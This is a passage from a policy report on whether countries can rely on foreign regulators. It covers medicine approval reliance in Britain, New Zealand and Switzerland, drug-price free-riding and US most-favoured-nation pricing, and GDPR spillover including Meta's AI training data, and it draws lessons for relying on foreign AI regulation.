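| Britain, Recognition A | One | Limit of 60 days |
| Britain, Recognition B | One | Limit of 110 days, plus up to 60 for the company's answers |
| Switzerland, Article 13 | One | Median of 391 days for new active substances in 2025 |
| New Zealand, abbreviated | One | Average of 116 working days in 2024/25 |
| New Zealand, verification | Two | Limit of 30 working days, after up to 10 for checking |

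The new route disappointed some of its early supporters. *The missed opportunity for faster medicine approval* (Crampton, 2025) argued that few New Zealanders on holiday in Europe would refuse a prescription because Medsafe had not evaluated the drug. The New Zealand Initiative, the think tank that published the article, complained in its submission on the bill that the route covers only a limited subset of the medicines that trusted regulators have approved. The health ministry acknowledged that the coalition agreements had limited its analysis, and its own review panel found that analysis unconvincing because it considered so few options. New Zealand has the strongest evidence of deliberate reliance, since its law gives weight to foreign decisions, but the official analysis came after the political decision.

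### Why the arrangement works

Reliance works for medicines partly because an agency can check from documents that a product is the one its foreign counterpart approved. The company must also tell the regulator when it later changes the factory or the manufacturing process.

The company wants the approval, so it collects the foreign reports and pays for their translation. The MHRA says the foreign regulator has no duty to send it anything. Many agencies publish a version of their assessments, but relying agencies want more. MHRA guidance requires a complete report with only personal information removed. In New Zealand, companies objected that collecting two full sets of reports was a lot of work, and noted that Singapore asks for only one. One suggestion was to accept a public report from the second agency. Medsafe refused because its confidence in a medicine would come mainly from the foreign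 scientists' reasoning, which it has no time to reconstruct.

Companies cover most of the cost through fees. In New Zealand, the highest fee for a new active ingredient is NZ$106,503 for a full review, NZ$53,252 with one foreign approval and NZ$42,601 with two. Each fee includes NZ$30,000 for monitoring the medicine once it is on sale. The part that pays for the approval falls from NZ$76,503 for a full review to NZ$12,601 with two foreign approvals, about a sixth as much. Four of the five organisations that commented thought the new fee too high for so little assessment. The New Zealand Ministry of Health replied that monitoring costs the same however a medicine was approved. New Zealand relies on foreign regulators for the review but still pays in full for the local work they cannot do.

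Fast decisions don't necessarily bring medicines to patients much sooner, because a country that accepts foreign approvals still depends on companies to apply. In 2025 companies applied to Swissmedic a median of 405 days after they applied to the FDA, and Swiss approval came 485 days after the American one. Most of that delay arose before Swissmedic received the application. New Zealand registered 131 of 441 modern medicines launched internationally between 2011 and 2020, the lowest number among 20 rich countries, according to research for its medicines industry. The health ministry attributes this chiefly to the small market and slow public funding, and considers approval times a relatively minor factor.

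### When the foreign judgement is wrong or disputed

Agencies that read the same evidence usually agree. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2020), from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 new drug applications between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% at first and 98% in the end. When they differed, it was usually because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked.

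Figures that suggest more disagreement between regulators often measure something else. *FDA vs. EU Drug Approval* (Dinerstein, 2023) summarises research on 206 drugs that the FDA approved from 2017 to 2020. About 79% later won approval from at least one regulator in Australia, Canada or Britain. Dinerstein treats the rest as disagreement, but they can include drugs whose makers never applied there. The bodies that advise on public funding in those countries reviewed 105 drugs and recommended against 42, sometimes because of price. A health service can decline to buy a drug even when the regulator considers it safe and effective.

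Regulators rarely disagree about a drug, but when they do, agencies that rely on their decisions have to choose a side. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, based on its effect on a protein in the brain. The EMA's committee recommended refusal that December. Under today's British rules, the company could cite the American approval on the slower route, but it would have to declare the European refusal, and the MHRA would have to form its own view. New Zealand's two-approval route would exclude the drug because the American approval was conditional and a recognised agency had turned it down.

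Requiring two approvals protects against one agency's mistake less than it appears to, because both agencies review largely the same trials from the drug's maker. American and European regulators both approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it worldwide in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed a different weakness. In Europe, the manufacturer hires a private certifier to review an implant before sale, and no public agency has to approve it. If the manufacturer's quality system and design pass, it can put the CE mark on the implant and sell it across the EU. Many countries outside the EU also accepted the mark. PIP's certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Meanwhile, PIP filled most of its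 implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its file. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, by which time several hundred thousand women worldwide had the implants.

TÜV Rheinland approved documents that described an acceptable product, but PIP was selling a different one. A country that accepted the mark without testing implants itself had no way to notice the difference. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory. The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and told the company about serious faults in how it made its saline implants, yet countries that relied on the European mark kept doing so for another decade.

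New Zealand's new route leaves some of the same gap. The company declares that its medicine is identical to the one sold abroad, and Medsafe later audits a sample of approvals by comparing parts of the dossier with the foreign reports. These audits would catch a misleading application, but not a factory that doesn't follow what an honest application describes, so testing and monitoring after sale matter a lot.

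### The FDA since 2025

Few agencies are as influential as the FDA, so trouble there tests how far other countries depend on it. In March 2025 the US health department announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs, promising to spare drug reviewers and inspectors. In June the agency offered selected companies vouchers for a decision within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. In August it narrowed its approvals of updated Covid-19 vaccines to people aged 65 and over and to younger people at higher risk.

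Britain and New Zealand did not formally downgrade the FDA in response. The FDA was on the MHRA's list of reference regulators in September 2025, and Citeline reported that the MHRA was looking at a pilot scheme for accepting American approvals. New Zealand included the FDA when it published its list of recognised agencies in February 2026, almost a year after the cuts were announced, and the FDA was still listed in July. In July 2024, before any of this happened, New Zealand officials had listed public mistrust of the FDA as a risk to confidence in the new route. They proposed to manage that risk with clear procedures and eligibility criteria.

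The FDA's approval times give no obvious reason for alarm. The FDA took a median of 266 days to authorise the new drugs in Swissmedic's comparison for 2025, against 420 at the EMA and 392 in Switzerland. But many of those applications arrived before the cuts, and approval times are weak evidence of how carefully regulators reviewed the drugs.

The relying countries' rules would catch some kinds of decline in a foreign regulator's standards and miss others. Britain does not consider emergency approvals, and New Zealand accepts neither emergency nor conditional ones. But a full approval granted after a one-month review would qualify in both countries if the company met the other conditions, unless the agencies changed their lists. New Zealand is better protected because another recognised agency must also have approved the medicine. In Britain, the company chooses which foreign approval to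 cite, so more depends on the MHRA's own check.

Some foreign policy changes would take effect in New Zealand automatically. Because New Zealand usually takes the more restrictive wording, an American limit on who may use a drug could become a New Zealand limit unless Medsafe asked for something else. Vaccines would probably avoid this because products whose value depends on local disease need an ordinary review.

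If the FDA became unreliable, medicines agencies that rely on its approvals could use those of European, Canadian or Australian regulators, which have reviewed many of the same drugs. Its inspections would be harder to replace, because foreign agencies also accept one another's findings from the same factories. A government that relies on Californian and European safety law for frontier AI may have far fewer independent judgements available.

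### What relying does to the lead regulator

When New Zealand relies on an FDA review, the FDA loses almost nothing, because its scientists would do the same work anyway and the company has already paid for it. Who pays for the trials is a separate question that depends on drug prices. Reliance may also make a leading agency more attractive to companies, since its approval helps them enter other markets.

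When a competent agency relies on another's approval instead of doing its own review, other countries have one fewer independent review to use. Britain won't base a decision on a foreign approval that itself relied on another agency. Medsafe, New Zealand's regulator, likewise doesn't count approvals made through Britain's recognition procedure towards its two-approval route, though it would count a full British review. These rules prevent a chain in which every agency cites another and nobody has read the trials. If all but one agency relied on others, the world would have one review and no second opinion, which is the usual weakness of a best-shot outcome.

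Agencies can avoid this by sharing the work. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain divide a review among themselves, and New Zealand accepts the results as full approvals. Swissmedic authorised eight new active substances this way in 2025 and two through Project Orbis, an FDA-led scheme for cancer drugs. The median Access application took 395 days, about as long as one relying on another regulator's approval under Article 13.

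Cooperation between regulators is voluntary, and the New Zealand Ministry of Health warned that it was "likely to cease" if other regulators saw the country as a free rider that received data and gave nothing back. The ministry therefore made Medsafe's credibility abroad one of its tests for the new route. The simple model left out the loss of cooperation as a sanction. A lead regulator can't easily withhold the benefits of a safe drug from a relying country, but its officials can stop sending confidential warnings.

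Supporters of recognition argue that it frees staff for better uses, which is reasonable but harder to show than they suggest. IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators, recommends reliance as one way to cope with limited resources as products grow more complex. The gains may be greatest for agencies with very small staffs. By late 2025, 41 national regulators had joined a WHO scheme for registering diagnostic tests based on WHO assessments, and they registered 38 products in an average of 71 days.

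In richer countries the evidence is mixed. Swiss government figures show that Swissmedic inspected more clinical trials and hospitals in 2025, but it used reliance less for new drugs that year and lost almost 32 million francs, so recognition is unlikely to explain the extra inspections. New Zealand's deadline may even pull staff away from other duties. Medsafe expects assessors to drop all other work when an application arrives under the new route, and the New Zealand Ministry of Health concedes that switching between technical reviews may lower their output. Its earlier analysis had mentioned hiring three or four more people as another way to shorten the wait.

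## Drug prices: free-riding measured, and the payer's response

A country that pays less than others for a drug reduces the money available for research, because companies fund research out of what they expect to earn from sales. Accepting an FDA approval, by contrast, takes no money from the FDA. Economists can estimate the extent of free-riding on drug prices because sales and prices are on record.

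### Why a price is a contribution

A pill is a private good because only one person can take it, but the knowledge that a compound treats a disease safely is a public good, at least once the patent expires and any manufacturer can use it.

The knowledge behind a drug is also the expensive part. Dubois (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective*, puts the average cost of a new drug at more than $2 billion and notes that under 9% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. Another pack of an ordinary pill costs little to make. The company recovers its research spending from the gap between the price and the cost of making and distributing the drug. A health service that bargains the price down almost to that cost therefore contributes little to research, but its patients will still get the next drug if buyers elsewhere pay enough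 to make the research worthwhile. Small countries have the strongest incentive to do this, because their prices hardly change what companies expect to earn worldwide.

### What each country pays

Frech, Pauly and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical Pricing and R&D as a Global Public Good*, treat the rich countries as an unspoken alliance of the kind Olson and Zeckhauser described. Because each member acts in its own interest, together they would pay for less research than would be best for them all, and a country might contribute nothing if others already paid a lot. In 2018 the Trump administration's economic advisers argued that other rich countries did roughly that.

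To test the claim, Frech and colleagues estimated what 33 countries contributed to drug research in 2018. They took each country's spending on branded drugs and subtracted the cost of making and distributing them, which they put at 24% of the American price. British prices were 43% of American ones, leaving 19% of the American price as a contribution to research. That is 19/43 of Britain's $16.8 billion of spending, or about $7.4 billion.

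| Country | Contribution ($ billion) | Contribution per person ($) | Branded prices (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 289.2 | 884 | 100 |
| Switzerland | 2.3 | 264 | 53 |
| Japan | 28.9 | 227 | 49 |
| Germany | 16.5 | 198 | 53 |
| Britain | 7.4 | 110 | 43 |
| New Zealand | 0.3 | 73 | 44 |
| Mexico | 1.0 | 8 | 41 |

The United States paid 72% of the total. Turkey, the cheapest country in the sample, paid 14.2% of the American price, and if that is the cost of production, the American share falls to 67%. Other countries paid on average 1.8 to 3 times the cost of production, depending on the estimate, so their free-riding is only partial. A country can also contribute little because it buys few drugs. Mexico pays nearly as much for a branded drug as Britain does, but its people buy far fewer of them.

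Larger economies contributed disproportionately more, as the theory of alliances predicts. A country with twice the GDP of another contributed about 2.3 to 2.4 times as much. But when Frech and colleagues allowed separately for the United States and three other countries with big drug industries, they could no longer rule out that contributions were proportional to GDP.

They also count every dollar above the cost of production as support for research, assuming that competition between companies leaves little excess profit. American drug companies spend about a quarter of revenue on research and development, according to Dubois, and some of the rest goes to marketing and shareholders. The figures are more useful for comparing countries than for estimating how much research each country pays for.

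### Whether countries respond to one another

A country may pay a low price simply because its income is lower. Free-riding is clearer if it cuts its price when others pay more. Pertile, Gamba and Forster (2018), in *Free-Riding in Pharmaceutical Price Regulation*, looked for this response in the prices of 70 cancer drugs in 25 OECD countries between 2007 and 2017. They compared the first price that each country's health system paid with the average price in countries that had adopted the drug earlier.

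In the half of the sample with the larger markets, a 1% higher price abroad was associated with a domestic price about 0.16% lower, and 0.45% lower in the fifth with the largest markets. Countries with small markets did not respond to foreign prices. They seemed to pay the least that would persuade the company to sell to them, which is also a form of free-riding. Pertile and colleagues warn that none of this shows prices are too low for society as a whole, partly because outsiders don't know what research costs.

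Governments respond similarly when they fund research directly. Dubois cites a finding that when the American government increases its spending on research into a disease by 10%, other governments cut theirs by 2–3%.

### How many drugs the world loses

Chen, Comanor and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Distribution of New Drug R&D Cost*, tried to identify drugs that depended on foreign revenue. They started with the 70 drugs that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2017, leaving out those for rare diseases, and found five years of sales figures for 48. American sales made up about 71% of the revenue. A drug needed roughly $2 billion in those five years to be on course to repay its research costs. Twenty-two drugs reached that figure, 14 on American sales alone and eight only with foreign sales. One of those eight was the blood thinner Savaysa, which earned $92 million in the United States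 and about $4.1 billion elsewhere.

If other countries had paid only the cost of production, and companies had known this in advance, the world might have lost those eight drugs. But companies developed the 26 drugs that fell short of $2 billion, presumably because they had hoped for more, so $2 billion is a rough guide to which drugs they would have abandoned. Foreign buyers provided 39% of revenue for drugs that earned over $4 billion, but only about 14% for the smallest sellers. Chen and colleagues conclude that foreign governments pay above cost mainly because companies can bargain for higher prices, since a government trying to support research would have spent more on the drugs that needed help.

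How much drug research responds to money is disputed. Dubois lists estimates of how many more new drugs appear when the expected market grows by 10%. They include 10% from a study of American spending and 2.3% from his own work with colleagues on the 14 largest national markets. One estimate for vaccines is 27.5%.

The best argument that the loss is serious is that new drugs are worth far more than they cost. Frech and colleagues calculate that new drugs in the United States cost less than $40,000 on average for each additional year of healthy life, while studies of Americans' choices suggest they would pay over $200,000. On those figures, even the United States pays too little, and patients would lose far more from missing a few drugs than they save through low prices. The best reply is that companies drop the least promising projects first. Chen and colleagues judge that the eight drugs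 have moderate value and expect only a modest gain from higher foreign prices, although they concede that their data cannot identify drugs nobody developed.

Chen and colleagues still estimate a large total shortfall, though they say the estimate is rough and readers should not take it literally. If the United States contributed what it does now and the other OECD countries paid the same per person, adjusted for their lower incomes, the total would be about $750 billion, or 1.88 times the present amount. The other countries would have to pay roughly four times what they pay today.

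American price cuts would matter much more than foreign ones. If the United States paid the average price of the other countries and bought the same quantities, its contribution would fall from $289 billion to about $72 billion, and the world total would fall by more than half. In *Are Drug Prices Abroad Too Low?*, Frech, Pauly and Comanor therefore want rich countries to agree to pay more together, on the model of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer.

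### The United States ties its prices to other countries'

On 12 May 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to seek "most-favoured-nation" drug prices, meaning prices as low as those in comparable countries. According to ISPOR's *International Reference Pricing Comes to America*, the case for the order was that the United States has under 5% of the world's people but generates about three-quarters of the drug industry's profits. The policy compares American prices only with those in developed countries where GDP per person is at least 60% of the American level, according to *Spillover Effects of US MFN Policy on European Drug Access*, so companies can still sell cheaply in poorer countries.

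Semuels (2026), in *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices*, reports that Trump wrote to 17 large drug manufacturers in July 2025 and that Pfizer agreed to a deal in September. Twenty-six companies had promised by 31 August 2026 to match foreign prices for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and to move some production to the United States. In return they got relief from tariffs on medicines.

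The deals are narrower than the announcement suggested. Most Medicaid patients already paid little for drugs, so the savings go to federal and state budgets. Researchers estimated that the first 17 deals would save Medicaid $8.6 billion a year, only about 3% of what Frech and colleagues think Americans contributed in 2018. Some companies have told investors that the deals spare them price cuts in Medicare, the much larger programme for older people. Bilodeau (2026) also reports in *A hidden tradeoff in Trump's drug pricing deals* that the deals could obstruct other plans to reduce drug spending. The government kept the terms secret, but the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) obtained the Pfizer and Eli Lilly agreements through a freedom of information request and concluded that they favour the companies over patients.

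### Prices and launches abroad

Linking domestic drug prices to foreign ones gives companies a reason to avoid low-price countries. Suppose a company sells a million packs to an American programme at $100 each, and a European country would buy 200,000 at $40. If the American price must match the European one, the European sales bring in $8 million but reduce American revenue by $60 million. The company will either insist on a higher European price or stay out.

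Companies already behaved this way before 2025. Many European governments set drug prices by looking at what their neighbours pay. Luca Maini, a Harvard economist whom Semuels interviewed, found that manufacturers responded by launching drugs later in some poorer countries.

The clearest effect on prices so far is in Britain, which agreed to cover drugs at higher prices than before. In January 2026, Trump said he had pressed President Macron to raise the price of a drug, but the French presidency called this "fake news" (Kansteiner, 2026, *Trump's Davos drug pricing claims decried as 'fake news' by French presidency*). European governments have also considered setting prices together (Fattorini, 2026, *MFN sparks defiance from Europe’s larger nations, uncertainty among smaller ones*), which would make it costlier for a company to stay out. But Pertile and colleagues' model suggests that a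 single European buyer might not get lower prices, because it would be large enough to affect how much research companies do and so would have a reason to pay for it.

Launches seem to have slowed, though the cause is harder to establish. CRA's *Potential Impact of the MFN Model on Innovative Medicine* (2026) cites a Reuters report that drug launches in the EU fell by 35% in the ten months after the order. The cause is clearer in the case of Insmed, which had won European approval for its lung drug Brinsupri in November 2025 but held back the launch because of uncertainty about the American policy, according to BioSpace's *Trump’s MFN pricing expected to delay more European drug launches*.

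The overall figures need more caution because European patients were already waiting for new medicines. pharmaphorum's *European study shows inequality in access to new medicines* reports an industry analysis that found 49% of 168 medicines approved between 2021 and 2024 were still unavailable to patients, continuing a years-long trend. Alciati and Macaulay, in *MFN Shockwaves Beyond the US*, found that launches in Germany sped up, while companies kept selected drugs out. Povsic and Avissar, in *Most Favored Nation (MFN) in Motion*, think it is difficult to show that the policy caused the changes in launches.

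The bigger risk would come from extending the policy to Medicare. El Español's *La política de precios de Trump pone en riesgo* (2026) describes a modelling study in *The Lancet* in which matching prices puts three in four innovative medicines at risk of not being sold in Europe. Medicare would save four times what the companies sell in the reference country, so the companies would lose more by launching there than by staying away.

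### From prices to rules

When Britain pays less for a drug, companies expect less revenue and may cancel research that would have helped patients everywhere. But a small country that relies on California's AI law takes nothing from Californians, because others can copy a rule for free. The small country's chatbot users probably even pay part of the compliance cost, since the developer can spread it over everyone's subscriptions.

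Rich countries pay well above the minimum for drugs, partly because drug companies refuse to sell too cheaply. AI developers have no similar reason to insist on more oversight, so the drug payments may not mean that countries relying on foreign AI regulation will contribute to oversight. Hosting the industry also has a different effect. Japan and Switzerland, which have big drug companies, contribute more than their size would predict because some of the profit comes back to them, while a government that hosts AI developers has a reason to regulate them less.

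A lead regulator would also struggle to copy the American response. The United States saves money when it matches a lower foreign price, but a regulator that matched a weaker foreign rule would expose its own people to more risk. It is easier to imagine AI developers reacting like the drug companies, since a developer can also leave a small market instead of changing its product for everyone.

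## Data protection: who outside Europe gained from European law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is the usual example of the Brussels effect and one of the few laws whose spillover researchers have tried to measure. That spring, companies with customers on several continents had to decide whether to extend the new protections to people outside Europe.

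### What the law requires and whom it covers

A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Grounds include the person's consent and the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's interests. The company should collect no more than it needs and must tell people what it does with the data. People can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, demand deletion of data the company no longer needs, take their data to a competitor and object to some uses.

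Before 2018 the maximum fine for breaking data protection law varied by country from €12,000 to €600,000 (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*). It is now €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A website can also be jointly responsible for what its advertising and analytics firms do with visitors' data.

The GDPR's reach depends on where the company and the user are, regardless of citizenship. A company established in the EU must follow it for all its users, including those in Nairobi or Sydney. A company elsewhere must follow it only for people in the EU, and only if it targets them or monitors their behaviour. Someone in Australia who has a contract with a company in Dublin may therefore be protected by the GDPR, while someone there who deals with a company in California gets GDPR protections only if that company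 chooses to offer them.

### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

Microsoft (2018) announced in May that it would extend the rights at the heart of the GDPR to all its consumer customers worldwide. It acknowledged that the law didn't require this, and said it had wanted a national privacy law in the United States since 2005. By September, according to Microsoft, millions of people had used its tools for exercising these rights, including two million Americans.

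Facebook, by contrast, kept GDPR protection from most of its users. Everyone outside the United States and Canada had an agreement with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have protected almost 1.9 billion people. Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* (2018) reported that the company was moving 1.5 billion of them, including its users in Africa, Asia and Australia, to contracts with its American company.

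Microsoft mostly sold software and cloud services, so it lost little when customers deleted data. It had to build the privacy tools for Europeans anyway, and corporate clients with European staff wanted a supplier they could trust with personal data. Facebook got about 98% of its 2017 revenue from advertising, which relies on knowing a lot about users. It also earned much less from the people it moved. In the last quarter of 2017, it made $8.86 per user in Europe and $2.54 in the Asia-Pacific region.

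Keeping those users on Irish terms would have exposed Facebook to European liability in return for less than a third of the European revenue. Reuters pointed to fines of up to 4% of turnover, or about $1.6 billion based on Facebook's 2017 revenue of $40.7 billion. Moving users did not lower that maximum, because regulators calculate it from the whole company's turnover, but Facebook's treatment of those 1.5 billion people could no longer lead to such a fine.

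Facebook said the change made no practical difference because it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, SBS News reported in *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018). But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised only to follow the European law globally "in spirit". In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Europeans did have to opt in, but for many Americans it was on automatically, according to Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects*. This was among the allegations that Facebook settled with the American consumer protection agency for $5 billion in 2019. Unlike Americans, many of the people Facebook had moved had no regulator of their own that could punish a broken promise.

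Microsoft's offer to extend the rights was also voluntary, and a customer in Kenya could not take a complaint about it to a European regulator. In the month of the announcement, Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn moved its non-European users from Irish to American terms, which limited the group's legal exposure.

### What websites did

Peukert and colleagues measured what websites did, not what their policies promised. When a page loads, it usually connects to other companies' servers, which supply advertisements, videos or visitor statistics and may collect data about the visitor. They counted these outside domains on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, sorted the sites by the location of the owner and of the audience, and estimated how far the count shifted from its earlier trend when the law took effect.

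| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU website, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Other website, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Other website, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites that the law did not cover also reduced the number of outside domains they contacted. The fall was 2.2%, about 30% as much as at websites in Europe with European audiences. If this ratio were the spillover in the three-country model, it would be just above one quarter, the level below which the middle country should write its own law. The absolute change was small, because sites outside the law's scope contacted only about 15 outside domains each, and a 2.2% fall means one fewer domain for every three sites.

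It also didn't last, and within six months these websites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. The number of outside domains that set cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a returning visitor, went back to its earlier level and then fell again in October in all four groups. By then Apple had released a browser that blocked cookies used for tracking people across sites, and Firefox was about to block them too. Peukert and colleagues suspect that websites or their suppliers were reacting to these browser changes.

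The study has no unaffected comparison group, because any website in the world might have responded to the GDPR. It did check whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data, which broke in March 2018, could explain the fall. Calls to Facebook's servers dropped much more when the law took effect than after the scandal. The law also had the unintended effect of increasing Google's share of the worldwide market for these services, because Google lost fewer customers than its rivals.

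### What privacy policies promised

Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, including 357 of the most visited sites in the United States, none run by European companies. In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, the American sites rewrote almost a fifth of their policies' text on average. Much of the new text was about Europeans, so the rewriting is weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than its size suggests.

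Frankenreiter had 150 of the American sites' privacy policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to deletion. By October 2018, 52 sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. The average score out of nine was 2.98 for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans, and 58 sites promised Europeans more than Americans.

Companies used two methods to treat European users differently from others. Amazon and WhatsApp rewrote their European policies and left the American ones alone. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, which listed the rights to see, correct and delete data as options for users in the European Economic Area. Airbnb offered deletion to everyone in April 2018, but by January 2019 its policy said that people could request it "in certain jurisdictions". A country that had relied on the 2018 policy would have lost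 the protection without any change in European law.

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found much more spillover, with 75% of companies using the same policy on their American and European websites. This fits the theory that it is expensive for a firm to follow two standards. NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two researchers, gives the sample as 177 firms and adds that firms were more likely to extend the protections that cost them less. The strongest predictor of spillover was having an office in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European colleagues and in-house lawyers may persuade the American side of the firm to take the law seriously.

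### Why the studies seem to disagree

A single policy can still protect people unequally. Pinterest's counts as one text for everyone but reserves some rights for Europeans. Equal treatment can also mean weak protection for everyone, since 98 of Frankenreiter's 150 American sites failed to meet most of the nine requirements even for Europeans. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) found a similar division within policies. Of 123 large companies, 77 appeared to describe some practices specifically only in sections for places such as California or the EU, while the general part stayed vague. Brackin chose the companies deliberately, so the figure shows that the practice exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. Brackin has also not yet tested whether readers skip those sections.

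Peukert and colleagues found a change where Frankenreiter found little because they measured a different kind of protection. A company can limit the right to deletion to Europeans with one sentence. But removing an advertising tool from a page affects every visitor unless the company builds a second version. Frankenreiter accepts that his method would miss such changes. The two studies also covered different websites. Less popular sites made most of the cuts that Peukert and colleagues observed, while Frankenreiter's American sample came mainly from the top 500.

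The reason some firms gave everyone European rights is disputed. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to treat Americans and Europeans alike. If firms did this to avoid the cost of a second system, smaller sites should have done it more often, because that cost weighs more heavily on them. In his model, an online shop with 22 million monthly visits has a 23.5% chance of treating both groups alike, and one with 113 million has a 40.2% chance. A dating site the size of the smaller shop has an 80.6% chance. Having more European visitors made no clear difference. He thinks that dating sites want to reassure customers and that the largest companies may hope to persuade American politicians that a new law is unnecessary.

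Frankenreiter has the better evidence on what a country that relies on European law can expect, although seventy sites are few, and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's finding about European offices may reflect legal caution as well as cost, because companies in 2018 were unsure how far the law reached. Companies that wanted to separate their users did so easily, and the rest could decide to do so later. In ProMarket, he called the worldwide policies of Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm".

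### Meta's training data

Six years after Facebook moved its users, the effect this could have became clear with generative AI. In May and June 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Europeans that it would train AI on adults' public posts and photographs from 26 June. It relied on its legitimate interests rather than asking for consent. Because the GDPR lets people object to data uses justified that way, Meta had to give them a form for doing so.

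The Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints in eleven European countries, arguing that Meta needed users' consent, not just a form for objecting, and had made objecting needlessly difficult. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises it for the whole EU. The pause also delayed some of Meta's AI products in Europe.

Brazil had a data protection law modelled on the GDPR. On 2 July, six days after the new policy took effect there, Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, used that law to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' data, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. It objected to Meta's legal ground, the lack of clear information, the obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil later that month. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by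 email and in its apps, simplify the opt-out form and exclude the accounts of under-18s for now.

On 11 September, Meta's privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, appeared before an Australian Senate inquiry into AI. She first disputed that Meta had taken Australians' posts going back to 2007. When Senator David Shoebridge pressed her, she agreed that it had used adults' posts unless they had set them to private. That included photographs of children on their parents' accounts. Australians had no equivalent of the European form. Claybaugh attributed the difference to European law and would not promise Australians the same option.

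In 2018, Facebook moved users in Australia and other places off its Irish terms. Under those terms, Australians would have had a good argument that the GDPR covered them.

| Place | In 2024 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Objection form, then a pause from June | Training began in May 2025, with a simpler form |
| Brazil | Regulator ordered a halt in July | Training allowed from August 2024, with notices, a simpler form and children's accounts excluded |
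| Australia | No form | New privacy law in November 2024, without a right to object |

In December 2024, the EU's national regulators said in a joint opinion that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model, depending on the case. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training and include people's conversations with its chatbot in the data. The Irish regulator welcomed its clearer notices and easier objection form, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction, and training began on 27 May. Europeans got a notice and a way to refuse, but not the consent requirement that campaigners wanted. Even if someone objects, Meta may still use a photograph of them that another person posts publicly.

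The Australian parliament amended the country's privacy law in November 2024 to let people sue over serious invasions of privacy and to provide for a code on children's privacy online. The changes did not include a right to object, which the government had accepted in principle in 2023.

The case qualifies the idea that rules affecting an early stage of AI development tend to reach other countries. Training is about as early as a rule can apply, but Meta did not need a separate model to comply. It only had to leave some accounts out of the data, which it could do by country. A European's objection protects that person's posts but not an Australian's, even though both people may later use the same model.

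### Passing Europe's test

The GDPR also influences foreign governments. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to another country if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. Otherwise they need special contracts or another legal arrangement for each flow of data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that "adequate" means essentially equivalent to European protection. The Commission looks for rights that people can enforce and an independent regulator. It reviews its decisions at least every four years.

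A country cannot pass the EU's adequacy test by relying on European regulators to protect its people. South Korea made its data protection commission independent in 2020, and the European Commission found the country's protections adequate the following year. Crum cites Brazil's data protection law and California's 2018 privacy act as examples of the GDPR's influence, and says other governments have been keen to meet the GDPR's standards to keep data flowing. In September 2025 the European Commission published a draft adequacy decision for Brazil. Bradford describes adequacy talks as European pressure, while other scholars cited by Frankenreiter see them as cooperative.

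Some governments have satisfied the EU without giving their own people the same protection. Japan won an adequacy decision, the EU's approval for data transfers, in 2019 partly through supplementary rules for data arriving from the EU. These rules, for instance, treated information about sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive, a protection that Japanese people's data did not get. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so it negotiated arrangements under which American companies promise to protect Europeans' data. The EU's court struck down two of these, in 2015 and 2020, and a third has been in place since 2023. A country can also accept the inconvenience of going without EU approval. European regulators criticised Australia's law in 2001 for exempting small businesses and employee records, and Australia still has no adequacy decision.

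Davis said in the NYU Law interview that partial protection from abroad may weaken the case for reform at home, because people feel less need for it. Trade pressure can offset this effect. The data transfer test gives governments a separate reason to legislate, since delay costs their exporters money. Brazil's own law requires it to employ officials and argue with Meta in court, but it also let Brazil order the company to stop, while Australian senators could only ask questions.

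## AI models and features withheld country by country

Facebook separated its users in Sydney from those in Dublin by changing a contract. AI developers can also vary the product itself by withholding a model, feature or safeguard from a particular country. The benefit a country gets from relying on European law depends largely on how often developers do this.

### How often developers hold models back

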